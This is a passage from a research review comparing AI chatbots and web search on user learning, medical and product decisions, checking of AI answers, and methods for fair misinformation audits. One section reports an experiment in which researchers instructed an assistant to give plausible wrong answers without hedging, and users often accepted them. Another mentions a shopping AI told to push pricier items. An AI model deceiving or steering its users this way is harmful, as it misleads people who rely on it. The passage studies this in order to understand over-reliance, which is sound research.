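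Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, reached a similar result on US crime rates and vaccine safety. They ran two nationally representative survey experiments in which people used ChatGPT, used Google or had no help. ChatGPT users learned about as much as Google users, and both groups learned more than people without help. Both groups were similarly confident in what they had learned, but ChatGPT users understood the material they had researched better than Google users did.

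Conversations with AI can also weaken false beliefs that people already hold. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found this for conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*, but their control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic rather than searching the web.

### When a model knows more than its users

Some chatbots do very well on medical questions when tested alone but badly when people use them for help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios, usually two each. In one, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed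 the relevant conditions.

About three quarters of the participants used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Of these models, only Command R+ searched the web. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a site they already trusted, such as the National Health Service website.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose care about as well as the AI users but was significantly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of getting one right. If AI users named one a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time. The paper's abstract describes AI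 users as "no better than the control group" on both tasks, which understates the gap on conditions.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a relevant condition came up at any point in each conversation, which shows where the models' knowledge was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
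| Mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o and Llama 3, accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least as much again between the conversation and the user's final answer. With Command R+, the first drop was smaller and the second was larger.

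The early loss came partly from people not telling the chatbot enough. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message left out information the model needed. One person with a gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. A doctor would normally ask for these details, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

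Small differences in a description could also change the advice completely. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

The later loss happened because people could not tell the chatbots' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

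Much of this is a failure to inform people rather than misinformation. A chatbot that suggests two possible illnesses has not necessarily said anything false, even if neither is on the doctors' list. In the formula B = e·a + (1 − e)·r, a good part of the error would therefore fall under *r*, which is, among people who see no falsehood, the share who still end up wrong. An audit of GPT-4o's answers to the full scenarios would miss all of these errors.

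Simulated users did not reveal the problem either. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did poorly on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason for some caution about the simulated "lazy" reader in the earlier tests of search engines and AI summaries, although that reader only had to go down a list of pages without describing anything.

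The scenarios covered common conditions, and the participants weren't ill themselves. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The control group's success may also be due in large part to one very good public website that most British people know, so results might differ in a country without an equivalent.

### Choosing between products

Products are convenient for experiments because one option can be objectively best. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans to compare pairs of sport utility vehicles and choose the one with more cargo space for its length. Each person did this five times, using either links from Bing or answers from GPT-3.5, which did not search the web.

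The researchers chose the last pair because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. The model often gave the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with the seats down.

| | GPT-3.5 | Bing links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Correct choice, first four pairs | 95% | 92% |
| Correct choice, last pair | 47% | 93% |

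AI users were twice as fast as searchers, and just as accurate on the first four pairs. On the last pair, all 27 people who got a wrong answer from GPT-3.5 accepted it, and all 24 who got correct information chose correctly. In the formula's terms, the exposure rate was 53% and the acceptance rate was 100%. AI users rated their tool no less reliable than searchers rated theirs. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people did worse with a deliberately wrong AI summary than with plain links.

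Whether GPT-3.5 gave the wrong figure depended on how people asked.

| Queries on the last pair | People | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 |
| Two | 10 | 6 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 |

Most of the participants who asked GPT-3.5 once and got the answer wrong had pasted in the task's question verbatim, while those who asked once and got it right tended to reword it. Pasting in someone else's wording also led to worse results in the experiments with false headlines, though for a different reason. The participants who asked four or more times had split their search into more queries from the start, and GPT-3.5 answered all of those queries correctly. Nobody went back to question a wrong answer.

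The value of the faster tool depends on how common the hard cases are. AI users chose wrongly about 5% of the time on the easy pairs and 53% of the time on the hard pair. For search users, the rates were about 8% and 7%. At those rates, search users make fewer mistakes overall once more than about 6% of tasks are hard for the AI. The true threshold may be even lower, because the AI users' small lead on the easy pairs could be chance.

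In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make the errors easier to notice. All 120 participants used GPT-3, an older model, and some saw coloured highlighting on the numbers in its answers. A number appeared in red if the model gave it a probability of 50% or less. On the hard task, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who also saw high-probability numbers in green. The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again.

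Doubling accuracy with colour highlighting is impressive, but the researchers had set up the task so that the model would be unsure of its mistakes. They supplied the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task. Highlighting wouldn't help people catch an error that the model was confident about, and might make things worse by marking the error in green. The better of the two results is also far below the 93% that people achieved with Bing links in the first experiment, although the experiments used different models and aren't strictly comparable.

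A much larger trial, reported in *A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), found that ChatGPT users were faster than Google users and more likely to choose correctly. In *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions reports that the 1,503 American participants had to choose the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to set criteria, and that 59% of ChatGPT users found the best theme park, compared with 39% of Google users.

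If the participants were split evenly between the tools and tasks, the margin of error on that 20-point gap is about seven points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers removed people who had not followed the instructions, and if more of them came from one group than the other, the remaining groups might not be comparable. The institute's account doesn't specify which version of ChatGPT participants used or whether it could search the web.

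The two trials can be reconciled by how hard the answers were to find through search. A car's measurements are easy to find, so people with Bing links nearly always got the right answer and an AI could hardly improve on that. Information about the theme parks was harder to find, and most Google users got the answer wrong. ChatGPT could help much more there, provided that it was usually right. Its users could do well without checking its answers, and few checked them. Only 12% visited another website, compared with 73% of Google users. Not checking would have reduced accuracy in the 4Runner task.

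An article on the economics site ProMarket describes an experiment in which 265 people had €15 to spend on clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. Those who shopped with AI spent more than those who used ordinary search, without getting better products. But one of the three AI tools had instructions to steer people towards expensive items, and a high price isn't a false claim, so the experiment is only loosely relevant to misinformation.

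### Depth of learning

Even when the facts people find are correct, they can learn less about a subject from an AI assistant than from a web search. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) describes seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. Participants used either ChatGPT or Google to look up practical topics, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used ChatGPT developed shallower knowledge, put less information in their advice and felt less invested in it.

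Melumad, writing in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, says the difference remained when both groups saw an identical set of facts, so ChatGPT showing people less can't fully explain it. It also remained when everyone used Google, with one group learning from an AI Overview and the other from ordinary results. The researchers think people learn more when they have to find sources themselves and work out how they fit together than when they read a summary.

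Adding links to the summary did not help. In a version of the experiment with about 800 people, ChatGPT linked to its sources, but only about one in four participants clicked on any of them, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

These experiments measured how much people had to say, not whether it was true. Someone who writes three short, correct tips about tomatoes has shallow knowledge but no false beliefs, and longer advice has more room for mistakes. Shallow knowledge might later make people less able to recognise a false claim about the same subject, but the experiments did not test that.

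The setting may also have exaggerated the difference. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants were paid the same however good their advice was. People with no reason to try hard may just accept a summary, while a gardener with actual seedlings might keep asking questions. This is less of a concern because the researchers got the same result with topics that mattered personally to the participants.

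### Web access and newer models

Many of the tools in these trials answered without searching the web, so they were not AI research assistants.

| Trial | AI tools | Did the AI search the web? |
|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-3 | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral | No |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Only Command R+ |
| Melumad and Yun | ChatGPT, AI Overviews | In some experiments |

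Web access would probably have prevented the error about the 4Runner, because the correct figure is easy to find online. It might not have helped Bean's participants. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than the other two models, but its users named 0.34 to 0.43 relevant conditions on average, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for GPT-4o users and 0.55 to 0.67 for the control group.

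Only one political experiment here had the AI retrieve current news, and its result was worse for AI than the AISI trial's. Jaidka and Furniturewala randomly assigned 922 people in the United States and India to one of four ways of getting news, using either GPT-4o or Google News (*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*). GPT-4o users reported learning more but were worse at telling true information from false, particularly when they used it as a chatbot. The researchers also found that GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News for 80,640 political queries in 11 countries.

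That combination is worrying, because people who feel well informed have little reason to keep looking. But each of the four groups had only about 230 people, fewer than half as many as each group in the AISI comparison. Using Google News also favours search, because it is a dedicated news service and leaves out much of what an ordinary results page would show. Both studies may be right, since GPT-4o could be fairly reliable on long-running issues it had learned about in training but unreliable on the current week's news.

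The newest model named in the trials comparing AI with search is GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model well behind the company's current ones. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) asked 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether schools should require uniforms or whether to ban bottled water. Some used a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, and the rest used a search engine built on Brave's results. The paper does not mention whether the chatbot could search the web.

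Before and after their research, participants listed arguments for and against the proposal. Chatbot users came up with an average of 2.77 new arguments, and searchers 2.58. The researchers also scored how well people explained their own opinion, from 0 to 4. Chatbot users averaged 2.82 and searchers 2.85. The researchers had expected chatbot users to do worse on both measures.

This study also found no difference, but it could have missed a real one. The margin of error on the number of new arguments runs from about 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to about 0.8 more, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect only a moderate effect. Neither measure tested factual accuracy, so someone who picked up a new but false argument against bottled water would have counted as having learned something. Most participants had also probably heard many of the arguments already.

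Unlike in the other trials that measured time, the chatbot users were slower, spending about eight minutes on the task compared with five and a half for searchers. Yu and colleagues suggest that the conversations may have been more engaging or that the answers were long. The time savings in the older trials may therefore not carry over to newer chatbots, at least for open-ended questions.

Better models should make fewer errors, which would lower the exposure rate, but several of the problems in these trials came from the users. Even a more accurate model can't account for a symptom the user doesn't mention unless it asks about it. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether the people using them would too.

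Search has also changed since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, when few searches brought up an AI summary. Someone assigned to "search" today would often see an AI Overview first, so a trial comparing a chatbot with ordinary Google would partly compare one AI answer with another. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own search group. To measure what has changed for people who look things up, researchers would need at least three groups: one with plain links, one with links under an AI summary, and one with a chatbot that searches the web.

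## How often people check AI answers

A wrong answer does little harm to someone who checks it and finds the mistake. In the false-belief formula, checking mainly lowers the acceptance rate, *a*. That rate reached 100% for GPT-3.5's wrong figures in the car experiment. Other researchers have recorded what people click on during ordinary searches, or tested what happens when a reliable assistant starts giving wrong answers.

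### Clicks on live search pages

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26% compared with 16%), although Pew counted a session as over if someone left the browser for five seconds.

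These figures don't show that summaries made people click less. Google shows summaries mostly for questions, which a sentence or two can often answer, while someone looking for a particular shop has to click on something. Pew's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for the wording of queries and each person's habits and still found fewer clicks on pages with summaries, but it describes this as an association. Pew collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

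The causal evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). In January and February 2026, the researchers had 1,065 Americans install their Chrome extension. For one random group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the links up to fill the gap. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third went to Google's AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

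| Searches that triggered an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in the revised analysis that the researchers describe on ProMarket. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups clicked about equally often, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. The drop came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. Pew's gap is similar in size, so the summaries probably caused much of it.

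People in the AI Mode group clicked even less. They opened no outside page in 70% of searches, compared with 60% for people using Google as usual. But many people dropped out of that group, so Agarwal and Sen treat its results as exploratory.

### What a missing click means

People who see only a list of links often have to open one to get an answer, so their first click lets them read the answer and isn't necessarily a check on it. This probably explains much of why Google users visited other websites so much more often than ChatGPT users in the trial by Kaiser and colleagues.

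Searchers also seem to check very little. Someone who opens the top link and believes it has checked no more than someone who believes an AI summary. With the overview hidden, 46% of searches led to at least one click, and the average was 0.61 clicks per search. The difference is 0.15 clicks per search, so people opened two or more pages in at most 15% of searches. On searches where an overview would have come first, the top link got 0.23 clicks per search, compared with 0.09 for the second and 0.05 for the third.

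By one measure, people who see an overview might check more. They opened an outside page in 28% of searches, which gave them a second text to compare with the summary. But this measure overstates how often they check, because some of those people will have skipped the summary or opened a page to buy something. Searchers can also notice from the titles and extracts on a results page that sources disagree, which click data can't capture. The experiment doesn't show which group checks more, but it does show that comparing several pages is unusual even without AI.

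### When a reliable assistant turns deceptive

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people caught errors, which clicks can't show. In the study, 917 people in the United States and Britain answered 8,253 questions about YouTube videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. One question was what the Louvre thieves had dropped.

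Each person had three rounds of three questions, with either short videos (under a minute) or longer ones (one to five minutes). One group had only the videos. A second also had an AI assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process them. The third group had the same assistant for two rounds, but in the last round the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers and never hedge, without warning participants.

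The researchers also recorded whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. These are the results for the longer videos, some calculated from the differences that Møller and colleagues report.

| Assistant | Correct, watched the relevant part | Correct, did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 50% |
| Accurate | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive | 81% | 17% |

Across both video lengths, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by 29 to 32 points among people who hadn't watched the relevant part, and by 5 to 9 points among those who had. People's average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, an accurate one or a deceptive one.

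Until the last round, skipping the video was fairly sensible, because people who had the accurate assistant and didn't watch did about as well as people who watched without an assistant. Among people with longer videos whose assistant stayed accurate, the share of questions answered using only the assistant rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third. But relying only on the assistant leaves people unprotected when it is wrong.

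Some people became suspicious when the assistant was deceptive. With short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video for 15.7% of questions when the assistant was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was accurate. With longer videos, the difference was smaller, at 13.8% compared with 9.9%.

The drop of 5 to 9 points probably understates how much the assistant misled people who both watched and asked. In about half of the cases where someone watched the relevant part in the deceptive round, they never asked the assistant about the question, so they never saw a false answer. If the whole drop came from the other half, accuracy in those cases fell by roughly 9 to 19 points.

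People chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways, so watching may help less than the table suggests. With the deceptive assistant and longer videos, people hadn't watched the relevant part for about 60% of their answers, which implies that about 57% of all answers were wrong. If watching accounts for the full difference in the table, reducing the unwatched share to 40% would lower the share of wrong answers to about 45%.

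The deceptive assistant was wrong about 90% of the time, far more often than the AI tools in most audits. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of how readily people accept errors, but not of how often they encounter them. It also had no group that used web search.

### Who checks, and where

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who could use a chatbot and web search together. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers were wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's answer was Asian elephants, the subject of a later and more famous study.

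A button below the chatbot opened a page of Google results without an AI summary. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Most people either always checked or never did, with 82 opening at least one page that wasn't from an AI tool for every one of the six questions and 63 never opening one.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check the answers elsewhere. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". There was no detectable difference in how often people checked wrong answers and correct ones. They were more likely to open ordinary web pages when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but this suspicion also led them to reject correct answers.

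Some participants had a neutral chatbot and others had a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Warmth had no measurable effect on checking. When the chatbot was wrong, though, the odds of people agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, but narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, but it may make people agree more whether or not the answer is correct.

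People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or a search summary, gave more correct answers. Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that AI tools can efficiently combine many sources, while people searching the web may have settled for a single page that agreed with the chatbot. The choice of questions also put web search at a disadvantage, because the researchers looked for questions on which sources conflicted and took the wrong answer options from common misleading search results.

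The link between AI sources and accuracy is only a correlation. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used more than usual. They may just have been better at this kind of task. When the researchers analysed the chatbot's right and wrong answers separately, the link was significant only for the right ones. So the study gives little evidence that a second AI tool helps people catch the first one's mistakes.

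These participants opened another source on more than 60% of questions. That is probably more often than people normally check, because the participants had a search button in front of them, could earn a small reward, and had all agreed to install tracking software.

### Citations that reassure without being opened

Citations are meant to make AI answers easier to check, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and adult vaccines. Some learned that AI had written the text, while others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the text less when they thought it came from AI.

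Li and Aral found that adding citations to AI answers raised people's trust in them, and that invalid or made-up citations raised it as much as valid ones. This is a serious weakness, because the pages that AI answers cite often don't support them. But Li and Aral changed only the links, not the answers, so their result doesn't show how many people would believe a false claim because it had a citation. Aral and colleagues report that citations increased trust more among people with less education and people who had not worked in technology.

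*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people looked at the citations in AI answers. The 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others came at random from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could hover over it to see the web address.

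People looked at a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and 42% of the people who saw citations looked at one at least once. Even these figures include cases where someone only glanced at a web address. People who looked tended to trust the answer less, though they may have looked because they already had doubts.

Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Participants couldn't tell whether the citations were relevant without hovering over a citation number, so unless the difference was due to chance, it must have come from the minority who did. The numbers alone seem to have reassured everyone else.

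Even people who check may not consult an independent source. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students as they used Microsoft's Copilot. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy but didn't make the students feel they needed to check them. Those who did check often went to the same sources as Copilot, which can reveal where Copilot misreported a source but not where the source itself is wrong.

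### Aids to checking and how to compare tools

Marking doubtful statements is one of the few aids that researchers have tested. Spatharioti and colleagues found that colour highlighting roughly doubled the share of people who made the right choice on a hard task. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust whether it marked the AI's confidence as high or low. These results may be compatible, because Li and Aral measured trust in a fixed text, while Spatharioti's participants could ask again. Li and Aral also never tested their green high-confidence highlighting without the orange low-confidence highlighting.

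Offering more citations had a modest benefit in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. People given five citations were more likely to look at a citation than people given only one, but they didn't trust the answer any more. Aral and colleagues propose linking every significant claim to the exact passage that supports it, but they don't report testing this. Such links would make each check quicker but wouldn't help people who never click.

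None of this evidence shows whether people check AI answers less than they check search results. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on medical questions that comes closer. People with an AI tool checked other sources less and were less accurate than people without one, but the researchers relied on participants' own reports of what they had checked.

A better test would randomly assign people to a tool and show them all the same false claim. It would then record whether they opened a source other than the one that supplied the claim, and whether they still believed the claim afterwards. Opening the first link on a results page would not count as a check.

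The technology for such a test already exists. Agarwal and Sen's extension can change a live Google page without most people noticing. *The Washington Post* has also compared ordinary search on its site with a version that put an AI answer above the results, using the same articles for both. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses that experiment, which involved 37,561 readers.

Researchers would also need to keep errors about as rare as they are in real products. Yazan's participants saw a wrong answer on half of their questions, so they had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose chatbot is wrong one time in ten. Testing rare errors would take many more questions or participants, because most answers would contain no error to catch.

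## How to compare misinformation rates fairly

To compare AI research assistants with web search fairly, researchers first need to choose suitable questions and a single set of scoring rules for both tools. They also need a large sample, partly because errors are rare, but a large sample can't make up for unsuitable questions or inconsistent scoring.

### The mix of questions

An error rate only describes the kind of questions that produced it. Take some invented figures. Suppose 1% of the questions people ask a chatbot concern a false claim, and it fails on 30% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

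0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0030 + 0.0495 = 5.25%

An auditor who tested this chatbot only on false claims would correctly report a 30% failure rate, but that rate doesn't estimate how often it fails in everyday use. Questions about false claims produce only about 6% of its failures.

Which tool does better can also depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a search engine fails on 40% of questions about false claims but 4% of other questions.

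| Share of questions about false claims | Chatbot's failure rate | Search engine's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.25% | 4.36% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 22% |
| 100% | 30% | 40% |

AI research assistants and web search have equal misinformation rates when about 9% of questions concern false claims. A fact-checker's audit and a sample of everyday searches could therefore rank the tools differently and both be right, if the share of such questions is above 9% in one and below it in the other.

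Outsiders don't know what share of real questions involve false claims, and that share probably changes with the news. Researchers can test these questions separately from everyday ones, using many more false claims than everyday use would supply, and then weight the results. They should report the overall result under several different weights. They could sample the everyday questions from ORCAS, a collection of real searches that Grossman and colleagues used.

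A comparison can also describe either the questions in the test or all questions like them. NIST, the US standards agency, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test. Misinformation audits nearly always need generalized accuracy, since few readers care only about the particular rumours tested.

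A fair comparison should test each false claim in a neutral and a leading version and report the results separately. It should also give a separate figure for prompts that ask a chatbot to write propaganda. Wording that suits one tool may be unnatural for another, because people often type keywords into a search engine and full sentences into a chatbot. Wording can also change what a search engine shows. Grossman and colleagues got an AI Overview for 86.2% of one set of questions but 76.5% of the same questions reduced to keywords.

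### What counts as a failure

Only the exposure rate and the false-belief rate apply to both a list of links and an AI answer. Researchers should choose one of them as the main outcome before they see any results.

Measuring the exposure rate also requires a rule for scoring a page of links. NPR passed any page with one sound, relevant link, which is lenient, but failing every page with a false link would be harsh. A compromise is to weight each of the top three links by its share of their clicks. When Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews that would have come first, 62% of those clicks went to the first link, 24% to the second and 14% to the third. A page whose only false link was the first would therefore get an exposure score of 0.62, and one whose only false link was the third would get 0.14.

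The weights come from ordinary searches, so they may not fit someone checking a rumour, who may look for the headline that agrees with it. A fair comparison would therefore score the pages by at least two rules and report whether the better tool changes with the rule.

Refusals and partial debunks also make rates hard to compare. In NewsGuard's August figures, chatbots got worse or better depending on whether a refusal counted as a failure. Auditors can avoid this problem by publishing separate counts of full debunks, partial debunks, refusals and false answers. For search, a results page with nothing relevant on it is roughly equivalent to a refusal, and a page that mixes false links with sound ones is roughly equivalent to a partial debunk.

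### Dates, versions and settings

A correct answer can become wrong between the day a tool gives it and the day someone grades it. Graders should therefore judge every answer by what was true, and what a reader could have known, on the day of the test. Saved copies of the results and cited pages make this possible.

Some researchers choose questions whose correct answers depend on the date. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) uses facts that change, such as drug labels, company filings and people's deaths, so a grader can recognise an outdated answer. For two weeks in February 2026, Stanford HAI wrote daily multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting, and the best chatbot answered 95.6% of them correctly.

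All the tools should get the questions on the same day. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, partly because new fact-checks appear. This problem also weakens a common reply from AI companies. When Full Fact reported errors by Gemini in August 2026, Google said it had put the same claims to the Gemini website and found them "consistently debunked". But Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it, and both the model and the available fact-checks could have changed by then.

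Google also objected that Full Fact had tested outdated models through a developer channel, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Developer access lets researchers choose a model version, while an app may not show which one it is using. But people use the app, which may search the web or apply safeguards differently. The best compromise is probably to run the main test in the app and repeat part of it through the developer channel to see how much the results differ.

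Account type, location, language and earlier conversations can change a chatbot's answer. Language alone can matter more than the differences between leading products. In the Stanford HAI test, chatbots averaged 79.3% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% on those from the other five services. For search, researchers should likewise specify the search engine, the location, whether the browser was signed in and whether an AI summary appeared above the links.

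### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a chatbot fails on three of 30 questions. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 30) = 0.10 ± 0.107

or about −1% to 21%, and a negative failure rate is impossible. With no failures at all, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if 30 good answers proved that the tool never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For three failures in 30, it runs from about 3% to 26%. For none in 30, it runs from zero to about 11%.

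Comparing two tools takes many more questions. Researchers usually want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If one tool fails 10% of the time and the other 15%, the number of independent questions needed for each is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

Everyday errors are even more expensive to compare. Telling 4% from 5% takes about 6,700 questions per tool.

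Asking every tool the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because some questions are hard for all of them. If two tools get different questions, one may do worse just because its questions were harder. When they get the same questions, only those that exactly one tool fails help to tell the tools apart. Suppose both tools fail on the same 7% of questions, the better one alone fails on another 3%, and the worse one alone fails on another 8%. Their failure rates are still 10% and 15%, but about 340 shared questions are now enough.

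Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision. He says that pairing reduces the variance by a third in his example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. But his formula gives a reduction of a half, which is close to the saving above.

A chatbot's results on two wordings of the same claim are not independent. A chatbot that finds a good fact-check will probably debunk both, and one that finds only propaganda may fail on both. If results for the two wordings always matched, 30 questions about 15 claims would carry only as much information as 15 independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much as 20.

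Miller gives the example of a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, or 2,500 questions in total. Accounting for the repetition raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the test was only as informative as about 700 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calculates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their rewordings. It also cites an estimate that typical standard errors in tests of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

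In the NPR test, 12 of 180 chatbot answers and 18 of 120 search results pages failed, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. If all 300 results were independent, the margin of error would be about 7.4 points, and the gap would be statistically significant. But the test used only 15 claims, and if results for the same claim had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would be about 12 points. Every tool answered the same questions, which would recover some of that precision. The chatbots' lower failure rate is still more likely real than not, but 15 claims are too few to rule out chance.

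For a fixed number of answers, asking more questions gives a more precise estimate than repeating the same ones. In Miller's example, questions range evenly from those a model never gets right to those it always does. Compared with asking each question once, asking it twice cuts the variance by a third and asking it six times cuts it by five ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If a researcher can collect 600 answers, asking 600 questions once each would give a standard error about 40% smaller than asking 100 questions six times each.

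Some repetition is still useful because it shows how much a tool's answers vary between runs. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews less consistent between runs than ordinary results. Researchers could measure this with fairly little effort by repeating a random subset of questions several times, as long as they average the runs for each question instead of counting every run as new evidence.

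A comparison of ten tools involves 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, adjusts for every pair instead of only those a researcher chooses to report.

### Graders and their mistakes

Graders should not know which tool produced an answer. The EBU's organisers removed the assistants' names, but in a comparison with web search, graders could still tell a list of ten links from a chatbot's reply. Organisers could instead copy the relevant statements from the replies and the linked pages into a plain list, so that graders could judge each statement without seeing where it came from. Someone else could then apply the rule for scoring whole pages.

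Even blind graders make mistakes, and two numbers describe them. When a grader checks whether pages support an answer's statements, *sensitivity* is the share of supported statements that it marks as supported, and *specificity* is the share of unsupported statements that it marks as unsupported. The observed support rate includes the supported statements that the grader recognises and the unsupported ones it wrongly accepts:

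observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds support for 45% of statements, the share actually supported is (0.45 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 54%.

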